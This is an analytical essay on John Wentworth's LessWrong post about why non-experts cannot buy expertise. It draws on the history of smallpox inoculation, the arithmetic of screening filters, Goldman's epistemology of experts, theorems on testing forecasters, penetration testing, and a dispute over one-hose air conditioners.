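# John Wentworth's "What Money Cannot Buy" and the problem of recognizing expertise

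## The argument that knowledge cannot simply be bought

*What Money Cannot Buy* is a short essay that John Wentworth posted on 1 February 2020 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Wentworth argues that money alone does not buy knowledge, because a person without expertise in a field cannot tell the people who have it from those who only claim it. He had left a job as a data scientist around late 2018 to do independent research, much of it on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. The difficulty he describes predates AI and extends beyond it. It affects people who want expert work done and cannot do it themselves, such as a patient choosing a surgeon, a chief executive hiring a security firm or a foundation deciding which scientists to fund.

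The essay quickly found readers. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, lists it as the highest-scoring post of that month, with 386 points and 53 comments. In LessWrong's later annual review of posts from 2020, users nominated 400 posts, and 211 users voted on the 121 that had received at least one written review, according to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*. Wentworth's essay was included in *The Carving of Reality*, the printed selection from that review, which was published in August 2023 and contains 43 essays by 29 authors, according to the announcement, *Book Launch*. Such votes show that people found an idea useful, but they are weak evidence that it is true.

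### The design paradox and its generalization

The idea comes from Paul Graham, a programmer and essayist who later co-founded the startup investor Y Combinator. In *Great Hackers*, Graham (2004) wanted to explain why American cars were so ugly. He argued that car companies could not solve the problem by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste cannot tell which designers are great. They cannot judge a designer's portfolio, and they cannot rely on awards or previous jobs, which in Graham's view depend mainly on fashion and schmoozing, with ability a distant third. He called this the design paradox. He saw the same problem in software, where an executive who does not program cannot tell which programmers are good, and his advice to such people on how to manage programmers was to "give up."

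Wentworth extends the pattern to expertise in general, and computer security shows why the problem can be worse than in design. If nobody has broken into a company's systems, the defences may be excellent, or no capable attacker may have tried. The executive who paid for the defences can't tell which, unless the company also pays someone to attempt a break-in.

1. In some fields an outsider cannot tell good performance from bad, even after seeing it.
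2. These fields contain many fake experts, people who claim expertise and lack it. Some know that they lack it and some sincerely believe they have it.
3. A buyer who cannot tell real experts from fake ones pays whoever looks most convincing, and a higher fee attracts both.
4. So there is no price at which the buyer can count on getting good performance.

Wentworth argues that learning a field before hiring does not avoid the problem, because fake experts also teach. They write books and give courses, often in good faith, so a beginner choosing a teacher faces the same difficulty as a buyer choosing a contractor. A commenter on one of his later posts warned that someone who sets out alone to acquire rare knowledge may become another person who is sincerely wrong, and advised beginning with textbooks of settled science. That is sensible, but it works only in fields that have such textbooks,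 and a newcomer must already know which fields those are.

Taken literally, the conclusion is too strong, because a buyer who picks blindly will sometimes pick well. The argument supports the weaker claim that money does not improve the odds. If one claimant in ten is a real expert, a buyer who cannot tell them apart still has one chance in ten after paying ten times the fee. Even this claim holds only if the buyer cannot distinguish them at all. A rich buyer could improve the odds by using any sign that is slightly more common among real experts than fake ones, and Wentworth later suggests a few.

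Graham also thought that even programmers cannot recognize a great programmer on meeting one. When he first met Trevor Blackwell, whom he later considered one, he took him for "a complete idiot". The only reliable method Graham knew was to work with the person on something. If he is right, knowing a field is necessary but not sufficient for recognizing talent in it.

Graham's car example, however, is less hopeless than he suggests. A manager with no taste can show two models to several hundred customers and count how many prefer each. Graham would answer that this measures popularity, not beauty, but a company that wants to sell cars may be content with popularity. Counting results without understanding them is therefore an alternative to expertise, and it matters a good deal for Wentworth's main historical example.

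### The smallpox case

Wentworth tells the story in his November 2020 follow-up, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*. Louis XV of France, one of the richest and most powerful people in the world, died of smallpox in 1774. That same year Benjamin Jesty, a dairy farmer in Dorset, protected his wife and children against the disease by giving them cowpox, a mild infection caught from cattle. This was some two decades before Edward Jenner made the method famous. Wentworth writes that all the king's money could not buy what the farmer knew. Thousands of healers of every school offered some protection against smallpox, and the king had no way to tell which one worked.

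But an effective protection, inoculation with smallpox itself, had been for sale for decades. A practitioner put matter from a patient's sores into a small cut, which usually produced a mild case and then immunity. In *Fire with Fire*, a historian's account of the practice, Bennett (2020) cites figures that London's Smallpox Hospital reported in 1755: about one in seven people who caught smallpox died of it, while the hospital had lost one of the 593 patients it had inoculated. The king's cousin, the Duke of Orleans, bought the service in 1756, when he brought the physician Théodore Tronchin from Geneva to inoculate his son and daughter. Louis XV would neither approve nor forbid it. His successor, Louis XVI, had himself inoculated shortly after coming to the throne in 1774.

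There are other reasons to doubt that the old king died because he couldn't recognize experts. Bennett notes that he had reputedly had smallpox as a child, and a man who thinks he has already survived the disease has little reason to seek protection from it. Jesty had published nothing, and his experiment was at most a few months old when the king died. Nobody brought cowpox to Versailles, so the failure was one of search and came before the king had any expert to recognize.

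Other courts' choices are more instructive. Lady Mary Wortley Montagu had come across inoculation in Constantinople, where her husband was ambassador, and she made it fashionable in London. In 1721 a group of physicians asked George I for permission to try it on prisoners. On 8 August the surgeon, Charles Maitland, wrote to Hans Sloane, the physician supervising the trial, that he would operate at Newgate prison at about nine the next morning (*Charles Maitland to Hans Sloane*). Six prisoners had agreed to take part in exchange for a pardon. According to the James Lind Library's *Thomas Nettleton and the dawn of quantitative assessments*, the onlookers included members of the royal family, apothecaries, surgeons and Fellows of the Royal Society. Five prisoners developed mild smallpox, while the sixth had no reaction and then admitted that he had already had the disease. The experimenters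 also sent one of the prisoners to stay near a smallpox patient to test whether the protection held.

*Unaccountable Subjects*, a study of the legal records, shows that these prisoners already held pardons, on condition of transportation to the Americas. Historians had long believed they were facing execution. The Princess of Wales hesitated even after the trial went well. Dundee Scottish Culture's *Charles Maitland, Overlooked Pioneer of Smallpox Inoculation* reports that a further experiment followed in February 1722, on orphans from a Westminster parish, and that the princesses Amelia and Caroline were inoculated only after it. The prisoners and orphans who bore the first risk had far less say in the matter.

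None of this required the buyer to know medicine. No one at the time, including the doctors, understood how inoculation worked, as the Royal Society's *Smallpox in the archives* points out, but the court could still see who lived.

The onlookers could see less than they may have thought, however. One of the six prisoners was already immune, which leaves five. If inoculation had been as deadly as ordinary smallpox, killing one patient in seven, all five would still have survived with probability (6/7)⁵, or about 46%. The mildness of their illness was better evidence than their survival, but judging mildness takes someone who knows smallpox. Hektoen International (2017) describes the early evidence as "by no means convincing", and two prominent deaths soon threatened to end the practice. According to Nakayama (2023), arithmetic rescued it. James Jurin, a physician and mathematician who was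 secretary to the Royal Society, collected the results of inoculators across England from 1722 to 1724. One of his correspondents, the Yorkshire physician Thomas Nettleton, had inoculated more than thirty people and lost none. Numbers on the scale of the later Smallpox Hospital's make it clear that inoculation was less deadly than ordinary smallpox. At one death in seven, about 85 of 593 patients would have died, but only one did.

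So a buyer who relies on a trial still relies on whoever counts the deaths, but a layman can check that count far more easily than a theory of fevers.

Paris asked the experts instead. In June 1763 its high court, the Parlement, banned inoculation until the faculties of medicine and theology had approved it. The theologians waited for the physicians, who set up a committee of twelve, six from each side of the dispute. The committee sent questionnaires to colleagues across Europe and in 1764 produced two opposing reports. The faculty then voted about two to one to permit the practice, but the minority wanted more information, and according to Bennett nobody ever formally broke the deadlock. The ban lapsed later in the decade. Wentworth's argument fits this case well, because a king who wanted to know which doctors to believe would have received no clear answer.

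The Empress Maria Theresa had doubtful physicians too. After smallpox struck her family in 1767, she recruited Jan Ingenhousz, a Dutch doctor experienced in the newer English methods. In the summer of 1768 he inoculated groups of charity children in a house near the Schönbrunn Palace. Satisfied with the result, she had him inoculate two of her sons and a granddaughter that September. The same year, Catherine the Great hired the English physician Thomas Dimsdale to inoculate her and her heir for £10,000 and a pension of £500 a year. Both empresses bought expertise with money, at a price few other people could have paid.

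The smallpox story therefore limits Wentworth's argument without refuting it. He assumes that outsiders cannot tell good performance from bad, but with inoculation they could, because the result appeared within weeks, a practitioner could repeat the procedure on hundreds of people, and deaths are easy to count. If any of those conditions is missing, the buyer again has difficulty judging. A ruler choosing a remedy whose benefit takes forty years to appear, or a strategy for a war that happens once, has no comparable results to count. A trial also requires that someone has already proposed the treatment. A buyer could pay to test inoculation because Montagu and others had put it forward, but in 1774 nobody was putting forward cowpox.

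### Knowledge as the bottleneck

Wentworth's follow-up essay takes the conclusion of *What Money Cannot Buy* as given and draws a practical lesson from it. He reasons about bottlenecks, using the example of the Haber process, the industrial reaction that turns one molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen into two of ammonia. With N molecules of nitrogen and H of hydrogen, the reaction can produce at most 2 × min(N, H/3) molecules of ammonia. If there are only a few grams of hydrogen, a million tons of nitrogen will yield no more ammonia than one ton would, because hydrogen is the bottleneck.

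Wentworth argues that money and power are like the nitrogen, in that having more of them does not help when knowledge is the bottleneck. Some order a president could give would probably raise national income efficiently, but no president knows which. Jeff Bezos could probably cure cancer in five years with a billion dollars if he knew how to spend it. The analogy depends on the earlier essay, because an ammonia manufacturer short of hydrogen can buy more. Knowledge can remain a bottleneck for a billionaire only if it is not for sale, and Wentworth thinks it is not because non-experts cannot recognize expertise.

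Wentworth thinks knowledge becomes the limiting factor at a surprisingly low income, in the low hundred thousands of dollars a year. He bases this on his own experience and that of people he knows. He thinks someone with that income who knew exactly which experiments would lead to a cure for cancer could probably get them done, and that regulatory approval would mostly follow because the profits would be so large. But investors who cannot distinguish real experts from fake ones would not recognize this person either. The example works only if the completed experiments convince people who could not have judged the plan, so it relies on the same kind of visible result as the smallpox trials.

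One commenter separated two claims in the essay. The weak claim is that things money and power cannot obtain can become the bottleneck. The strong claim is that beyond some level of wealth, knowledge is the most common bottleneck or the only one. The title suggests the strong claim, but the reasoning about nitrogen and hydrogen establishes only the weak one. The weak claim is close to trivial, since almost anything is the limiting factor somewhere, and a later reviewer at first dismissed the essay for that reason. The reviewer later used its slogan about a dozen times in discussions of career and strategy, after deciding that the projects being discussed were short of knowledge and not of money. This is the right way to use the slogan, because whether knowledge is the bottleneck depends on the project. Another commenter listed projects where it is not, such as feeding the homeless or paying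 for a known operation.

The most serious objection in the discussion was that the very rich need not pick winners. A president or a Bezos could "throw a lot more darts at the dartboard" by replacing old laboratory equipment, funding promising projects that lack money, keeping young researchers who would otherwise leave for industry, and building grantmaking institutions to reduce the uncertainty. The reply in the thread quoted Wentworth's own essay, where he had written that more money mostly buys more ability to "spray and pray", and that this is "not a promising strategy in our high-dimensional world."

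Whether funding many proposals at random works depends on how rare success is. Suppose one proposal in a thousand would work. A funder who backs 700 of them at random has about an even chance of including at least one success, since 1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ is roughly 0.50, and for a billionaire that may be a bargain. In a "high-dimensional" problem, though, success depends on getting many separate things right at once. Ten choices with ten options each make ten billion combinations, and if only one of them works, no funder can afford to try a useful share. Wentworth would rather spend the effort on what he calls gears-level models, which describe how the parts of a system affect one another. Researchers learn almost nothing about the next molecule when a random one fails to cure cancer, but establishing one link in the mechanism of the disease narrows every later search.

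The objector replied that science funding is not random, because panels scrutinize proposals and whole fields draw up ten-year plans. Another participant doubted that this helps, because such panels tend to favour established insiders, who have a poor record of predicting where the next advance will come from. The panels' filtering might even be worse than chance. On this view, a funder cannot buy the ability to choose the right things to buy, and hard evidence about who was right arrives too late to help. The objector answered that if better filtering is possible, money can buy knowledge after all, and if it is not, it makes sense to hand out some money at random.

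Wentworth's answer is persuasive where working solutions are extremely rare, but much less so where they are only uncommon. Funding many attempts also works only if someone notices which one succeeded. If a drug cured cancer, this would eventually be clear from the patients' recovery, but a president who tried a thousand economic policies at once would have great trouble finding out which had raised national income.

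## Judging the expert: signs a non-expert can use

*What Money Cannot Buy* suggests reading several competing viewpoints, looking for hobbyists and people with something at stake, and, in the end, practising the skill oneself. Wentworth calls the signs that rely on incentives leaky filters, because some fake experts get through them.

Reading several viewpoints protects a buyer from the first persuasive person they meet. But fake experts can also read their critics and prepare answers, and wide reading doesn't tell the buyer how much weight each view deserves. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people listen to everyone without sorting their sources. This brought them closer to the truth only under the assumption that confident people are more often right. Without that assumption, the most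 entrenched beliefs spread.

Penalties for failure screen out liars better than they screen out people who are sincerely mistaken. Suppose a security contractor earns a fee F if nobody breaks in, and otherwise returns the fee and pays a penalty S. A fake whose client avoids a break-in with probability p expects to earn pF − (1 − p)S, which is negative only if S exceeds pF/(1 − p). If nine in ten clients avoid a break-in by luck, the penalty must be more than nine times the fee before a dishonest contractor loses money on average. Few contractors would sign such a contract, but a fake who believes in their own methods might, because they think a break-in is very unlikely.

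Hobbyists have no fee to protect, so they have less reason to lie about what they know. They can still be wrong. Inventors of perpetual motion machines, for example, often work unpaid for decades. If buyers began hiring hobbyists, unpaid projects would also become an easy way to advertise.

### What a leaky filter is worth

Suppose 1,000 people claim to be experts and 20 of them (2%) are. A buyer uses such signs to filter the claimants. If 80% of the real experts and 20% of the fakes pass, the buyer is left with 16 real experts and 196 fakes. A claimant who passes is therefore real with probability 16/212, or about 7.5%. This is nearly four times the original 2%, but the buyer will still usually hire a fake.

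Several filters work much better than one if they are independent, meaning that among real experts, and likewise among fakes, passing one filter doesn't make passing another more likely. The odds that a candidate is a real expert start at 1 to 49, and each filter passed multiplies them by 80/20 = 4. After three filters they are 64 to 49, or about 57%. Five filters would raise the probability to about 95%, but the buyer would also turn away two-thirds of the real experts.

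| Filters | Real experts who pass | Fakes who pass | Chance that a claimant who passes is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Three, independent | 10 | 8 | 57% |
| Three, partly correlated | 13 | 71 | 15.5% |
| Three, and fakes pass each half the time | 10 | 123 | 7.7% |
| Three, and fakes pass each 90% of the time | 10 | 714 | 1.4% |

The partly correlated case assumes that people who pass the first filter are more likely to pass each of the other two, with a probability of 90% for real experts and 60% for fakes. A prestigious degree, a job at a well-known firm and an invitation to speak at conferences could easily be correlated in this way, since the degree helps someone get the job and the job helps them get the invitation. If the same people pass all three filters, the second and third add no information, and the chance that someone who passes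 is a real expert stays at 7.5%.

In the last two rows, the fakes have learned what buyers look for. When they pass each filter half the time, three filters help a buyer about as much as one did before. In the last row, they pass more often than the real experts, perhaps because they spend their time on appearances while the real experts work, so a buyer would do better to choose at random.

The share of real experts in the starting pool matters just as much. In *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, Wentworth imagines a few people who know how to raise national income among millions who wrongly believe they do. If ten people in a million knew, a president would need nine independent filters of the original quality before someone who passed them all was more likely than not to be a real expert. Only one or two of the ten would pass all nine.

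### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can justifiably decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He had doubts about most of them, even though choosing between two experts is easier than finding one real expert in a crowd of fakes.

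Laypeople usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument, or whether the conclusion follows from them. Goldman thought they could still learn something from how experts respond to each other in a debate. If one expert has a rebuttal to everything her opponent offers, and he never answers hers, she probably knows more. Goldman added that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. He also cited the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in the courts. A skilled fake can exploit rebuttals too. Laypeople can tell that someone has offered a rebuttal but not whether it is any good, so a fake who always has a reply would look better than a careful expert who concedes a point.

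Agreement among experts seems safer, but Goldman showed that it can be worth nothing. Suppose X and Y both believe a hypothesis H. The weight of their joint testimony is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable their agreement is if H is true with how probable it is if H is false. That ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

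If Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second factor equal 1, and Y's support adds nothing. The factor is still 1 if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, but equally often whether H is true or false, so even a thousand such followers add nothing. Y's opinion counts only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment. This is the problem of correlated filters again, and it makes it easy for a charismatic fake with many students to look well supported.

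Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because the people who grant them certify that a trainee has mastered the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental. A diploma is therefore only as good as the field that issues it, and a field without real expertise, such as astrology, can also set examinations. Goldman's own example is the mental health profession, which had many credentials even though the psychologist Robyn Dawes had cast serious doubt on its expertise.

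Evidence of bias is often easier for an outsider to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may not all be distortion, since companies may also choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Knowing who sponsored a study would help a buyer discount a paid advocate, but it would not expose a fake with no financial interest. A bias that a whole field shares is also hard to see from outside, because there is no unbiased rival for comparison.

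Goldman considered an expert's track record the most promising sign. A layperson in 2000 could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some knowledge the rest of us lack. A buyer who has verified a few experts this way can extend some trust to the people those experts trained and the colleagues they recommend.

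Luck limits this method when there are many claimants and few questions. Suppose the earlier example's 20 real experts answer every yes-or-no question correctly while the 980 fakes toss coins. After five questions, about 31 fakes will have perfect records, more than the number of real experts. After ten, only about one will. Goldman points out that many practical questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands, or an engineer who lands a spacecraft on the moon, is unlikely to have guessed. Getting the records is still a problem, and a juror listening to rival expert witnesses usually has no way to do it.

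### Forecasters who know how they will be tested

An expert's track record is harder to judge when the predictions are probabilities. One dry day does not refute a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain. The usual check is calibration, which *Calibeating* (2020) defines by long-run frequency. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecaster said 70%, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster gives. But someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of days can pass this check by saying 30% every day, which does not help a farmer decide when to harvest.

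A more elaborate test would catch that trick, but it could still be fooled, as Sandroni (2003) proved in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. Suppose a pass-or-fail test compares forecasts with outcomes over a fixed number of days, and someone who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can choose forecasts at random in a way that gives essentially a 95% chance of passing, whatever the sequence of wet and dry days.

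The proof treats the test as a game against an imaginary opponent who controls the weather and wants the forecaster to fail. Suppose first that the opponent must reveal a plan in advance. The plan may involve chance, so it amounts to a set of probabilities for the weather. The forecaster can announce those probabilities and thereby act as a true expert, who has a 95% chance of passing. So the forecaster has a good reply to every plan the opponent could reveal.

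The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both may randomize. Under fairly mild conditions, the result is the same whichever player has to reveal a plan first. The forecaster must therefore have a randomized plan that achieves about 95% without knowing what the opponent will do. Because this plan works against a hostile opponent, it also works against ordinary weather. It has to be randomized because an opponent facing a fixed rule could send rain exactly on the days when the forecast was below 50%, which would make the forecasts badly calibrated.

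Shmaya extended the result to tests that run forever, for practically any pass-fail rule a mathematician could write down. Olszewski's *Calibration and Expert Testing* (2015) surveys this literature under the name "strategic hypothesis testing". The theorems assume that the fake knows the test, and they show that a winning strategy exists, but not that a person could compute it.

They also depend on the tester's promise to pass true experts whatever the truth is. Stewart showed that a tester can generally do better by starting with some beliefs about which processes are likely and accepting a small risk of failing a true expert. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) instead restricts experts to theories that an observer could learn from data, and requires each expert to name a date by which they will have learned enough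 to make a sharp prediction. A true expert passes this test, and an ignorant one cannot manipulate it.

Buyers can also have rivals forecast the same events. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a fairly simple test can then identify the informed one of two experts within a fixed, finite time. The paper explains this using the opponent in the proof. If the opponent picks at random among several sets of probabilities, a lone forecaster can't distinguish this from using the average of those sets, and an ignorant forecaster can announce that average. This no longer works when a rival knows which set the opponent picked.

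For example, suppose a hidden coin toss each morning sets the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. An ignorant forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. An informed rival gives the correct figure each day. Over twenty days, the rival's forecasts would typically favor the actual outcome on eighteen days and the wrong one on two. The rival would then have assigned the actual weather (0.9/0.5)¹⁸ × (0.1/0.5)² ≈ 1,570 times the probability that the ignorant forecaster did. If the two had given similar numbers, the test might not have shown which was better, but the buyer would have lost little by following either.

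Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) uses a different comparison, called cross-calibration, which groups days by what all the forecasters said. In the example, it rains on about 90% of the days when the rival said 90% and the ignorant forecaster said 50%, so the ignorant one fails. A true expert is guaranteed to pass whatever the others do, and a false one fails unless the true probability law belongs to a small set. "Small" is meant in a topological sense here, and doesn't necessarily mean improbable.

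Comparing claimants helps most when at least one of them is a real expert. If only 2% of claimants are experts, two picked at random will include one about 4% of the time, and a buyer would need to pick about 35 to have an even chance of including one. Feinberg and Stewart found that a similar test can prevent several fakes from all passing when no true expert is present, but any test that does this will also fail some true experts.

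### Fields with no outside test

Nguyen calls a field obvious if an ordinary adult can recognize its successes, as when a mechanic gets a car to start. Anyone can also see whether it rained, and the court that watched the Newgate prisoners in 1721 had a similarly obvious result to go by. Nguyen is concerned with subtle fields, in which judging the result takes expertise too. Number theory is a plausible example, since a good proof may look no different from nonsense to an outsider.

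Outsiders can sometimes judge a subtle field through its connections to fields whose results they can see. Most people cannot assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors run. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognize expertise. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. He also describes cognitive swamps, which are not quite cut off but are hard enough to check that they work like islands for a time, and suggests high-end finance before the mortgage crash as an example. The swamp is probably the more useful idea for a buyer, because most fields have some outside test, but in many the test comes years late.

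The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because only non-experts need it, and they cannot tell who is good at giving it. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice already know something. Someone with partial expertise can notice that an adviser keeps making arguments that, on reflection, are better than their own, or points out details they had missed. They can recognize that a person is better than they are without being able to do what that person does.

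The same process can go wrong. People on a cognitive island choose advisers with the very judgment they hope to improve. Good advisers refine that judgment if it starts out roughly sound, but people whose judgment starts out badly wrong pick bad advisers, who confirm their mistakes and make them more confident, and nothing outside the field corrects them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can trap people who are neither lazy nor acting in bad faith. Credentials can't settle disputes on a cognitive island either. Libertarians and progressives, for example, may agree on who counts as an economist and still trust different economists.

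### Whether a little skill is enough

Wentworth's last remedy would produce Nguyen's partial expert, a buyer who has practised enough to judge. The third study in Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) bears on how much skill this takes. In it, 84 Cornell undergraduates took a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, the psychologists invited back the bottom quarter (17 students) and the top quarter (19), gave each student five other students' tests, and asked how many questions each test-taker had got right.

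The weaker students' marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37 on average, compared with 0.66 for the stronger students. Across the five tests, the weaker students' marks were off by a total of 17.4 questions, or about three and a half per test, while the stronger students' were off by 9.2, or about two per test. The weaker students did not lower their opinion of their own work after seeing better work. The stronger students raised theirs, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

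The groups were small, and the difference in correlation only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The weaker students also had some ability to judge answers, since a correlation of 0.37 is well above zero. They may have done worse partly because people mark by comparing answers with their own. If so, a student who got fewer than half the questions right, as the bottom group did on average, would mark down good answers that differed from theirs.

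The paper is better known for a claim about self-assessment, the Dunning–Kruger effect, which critics have attacked on statistical grounds. Fortune (2023) reported that the lowest scorers in the original work thought they had beaten 62% of test-takers and the highest scorers 68%. If everyone guesses somewhat above the middle, people at the bottom will seem very overconfident simply because they are at the bottom. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* objects that the usual analysis compares test scores with a gap calculated from those same scores. Neither criticism much weakens the marking experiment, which compared the marks students gave other people's tests with the actual scores. Ehrlinger et al. (2008) defend the underlying idea that recognizing a grammatical sentence takes much the same knowledge as writing one.

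Practice can improve judgment, at least where somebody already knows the answers. In their fourth study, Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic puzzles, then trained a randomly chosen half for about ten minutes. The trained students became better at telling which of their own answers were right. But the psychologists who wrote the training knew how to solve the puzzles. A buyer who wants to learn computer security or medicine still has to choose a teacher. Practising alone avoids that choice only if the work itself reveals mistakes, as when a program crashes.

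## Judging the work: when results reveal who is competent

A buyer who cannot judge experts may still be able to test their work. The LessWrong author lc (2022) argued in *"Just hiring people" is sometimes still actually possible* that companies already do this in computer security, which Wentworth had used as a hard case.

### Paying for a break-in

In a penetration test, outside hackers try to break into particular systems and report the holes they find in terms an intelligent non-expert can follow. According to lc, almost every Fortune 500 company buys these tests regularly. Surviving a thorough test is a good but fallible sign that a company will withstand attacks over the next couple of years.

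The executive still has to choose a testing firm, which seems to raise the original problem again. lc suggests trying several and keeping the ones that find a hole. This works because a hole is hard to fake. A tester who has got into the chief executive's email can prove it by showing them the emails. Suppose half of all testing firms are useless and the rest find a given hole 90% of the time. A firm picked at random has a 45% chance of finding it, but the chance that at least one of three finds it is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. Here spending more money does improve the odds, even for a buyer who cannot judge people. A clean report is weaker evidence, because useless testers also find nothing.

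Companies nevertheless keep hiring poor security chiefs, and lc mostly blames things other than the design paradox. Tests cost about $20,000 per hacker for five days, and simulating a foreign state's attack over three months or more costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many companies let the security chief arrange the test, which gives the chief a reason to pick a gentle firm or warn the staff. The firm hopes for repeat business, so it softens the summary, which is all the executives will read. If every test lasts five days, nobody learns what a more patient attacker could do. Some companies spend $100 million on security without paying to find out whether it works. Others know exactly how weak their security is but can't easily undo design decisions from years ago, or don't much care because a breach mainly hurts their customers.

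In a comment on the post, Wentworth largely agreed, but he argued that using hostile testers, running experiments and watching for bad incentives are themselves a kind of knowledge that carries over from one field to another. He called these "rationality skills" and thought them narrower than the general ability, resources and motives that lc credits. Wentworth seems right about the security chief who arranges their own examination, since an executive could prevent that without knowing anything about computers. If so, a buyer needs only one general skill instead of some expertise in every field, though money alone does not provide that skill.

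lc's evidence for the broader view is partly an anecdote. Tesla had hired a brilliant young hacker with an obscure degree and no gift for self-promotion, at well above its usual pay, before lc could recruit them. But the story leaves open whether someone at Tesla who knew security had spotted the talent.

lc makes an exception for failures that cannot be undone, and gives the evaluation of proposed solutions to AI alignment as an example. A penetration test is useful because the attack does no lasting damage and the company can repair the hole and try again. Where the only realistic test is the disaster itself, there is nothing comparable to buy. A startup that can afford to hire only one security chief faces a milder form of this.

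### The air conditioner dispute

Earlier in 2022, Wentworth had sorted Amazon's air conditioners by customer rating. The best-rated new one, with 4.7 stars out of 5, was a portable unit with a single hose. Such a unit takes in room air, moves heat from one part of it to the other, and blows the hot part out of the window. On a hot day, hot air from outside then leaks into the building to replace it. A second hose prevents this by letting the unit draw the air it heats from outdoors.

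In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth wrote that he had seen no reviews mentioning the leak, even one-star reviews. He argued that manufacturers have no incentive to fix a problem buyers don't notice, and that AI developers would likewise leave hidden problems unfixed no matter how much time they had.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought the flaw was real but modest. He estimated the share of cooling that a one-hose unit wastes as:

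(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

The heat that leaves with each unit of exhaust air is proportional to the difference between the exhaust and indoor temperatures, and the heat that comes back with the replacement air is proportional to the difference between the outdoor and indoor temperatures. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%.

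Professional tests did not settle the argument. The review site Wirecutter had found little difference between one-hose and two-hose units, but it had measured temperatures only within six feet of the unit. The US Department of Energy's efficiency rating did account for the leak, but it gave 80% of the weight to a test in which the outside air was only 3°F warmer than the room, so the leak hardly counted. Christiano thought the rating was somewhat generous to one-hose units, while Wentworth thought it was worthless. A buyer would have needed to know how the tests were done to judge whether to rely on either source.

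So Wentworth planned to fit a cardboard second hose to his own unit, and published the plan and both predictions in *Preregistration*. He would measure the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature once the room had settled. He was about 90% confident that two hoses would make the gap at least 50% larger, and his best guess was that it would double. Christiano expected one hose to lose 25–30% of the cooling, a little more than his formula gave. That means a gap 33–43% larger with two hoses, since 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and 1/0.70 ≈ 1.43.

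Both were wrong. Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* that the gap grew by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But he also found that the room was 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the unit switched off. Most of the temperature difference therefore came from the building, either because it warmed up slowly or because neighbouring rooms were cool. Including those 13 degrees in both figures makes any difference between the hoses look small.

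Wentworth then did an analysis he had not registered in advance, and told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason. He compared the indoor temperatures with the one measured when the unit was off, and found that two hoses cooled the room about twice as much as one. A commenter objected that it was only 82°F outside during the control run, compared with 85–88°F for most of the testing. The cooler weather lowered the control temperature, so this baseline made both set-ups look weaker and exaggerated the ratio between them. Subtracting the control gap of 13.1°F from the other gaps gives a smaller advantage for two hoses.

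| What is compared | One hose | Two hoses | Gain from second hose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor–indoor gap, low fan (registered) | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| Outdoor–indoor gap, high fan (registered) | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Indoor temperature against control, high fan | 2.6°F | 5.1°F | 96% |
| Gap beyond the control gap, low fan | 7.5°F | 9.6°F | 28% |
| Gap beyond the control gap, high fan | 5.6°F | 9.1°F | 63% |

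Another commenter modelled how fast the room was still changing temperature and again got a factor of about two. A third pointed out that a building takes around a day to settle, so each run should have lasted longer than that. With the temperatures Wentworth measured, Christiano's formula predicted a gain of 75% to 180%, mainly because the exhaust was at about 100°F instead of 130°F. But Christiano had also overlooked that air leaking through the building roughly halves the loss. After allowing for humidity as well, he settled on a loss of 35–40% when cooling from 85°F to 70°F. This gives two hoses a 54–67% advantage, which is above Wentworth's original threshold.

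The strongest objection in the comments was that none of this mattered to buyers. With one hose, the unit had cooled the bedroom to about 66°F on a hot day, colder than many people would want. One commenter had knowingly bought a one-hose unit because it was cheaper and had only one hose to reattach each day. Another found that just 3 of the 694 labelled models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses. Wentworth replied that a hose costs at most $20 and the unit $300–500, so even a 30% improvement would be well worth the money. The Dutch figure is consistent with both views, because shops would also stock mostly one-hose units if their customers had never heard of the problem. Nobody tested the disputed claim by explaining the problem to a group of buyers and asking which unit they would choose.

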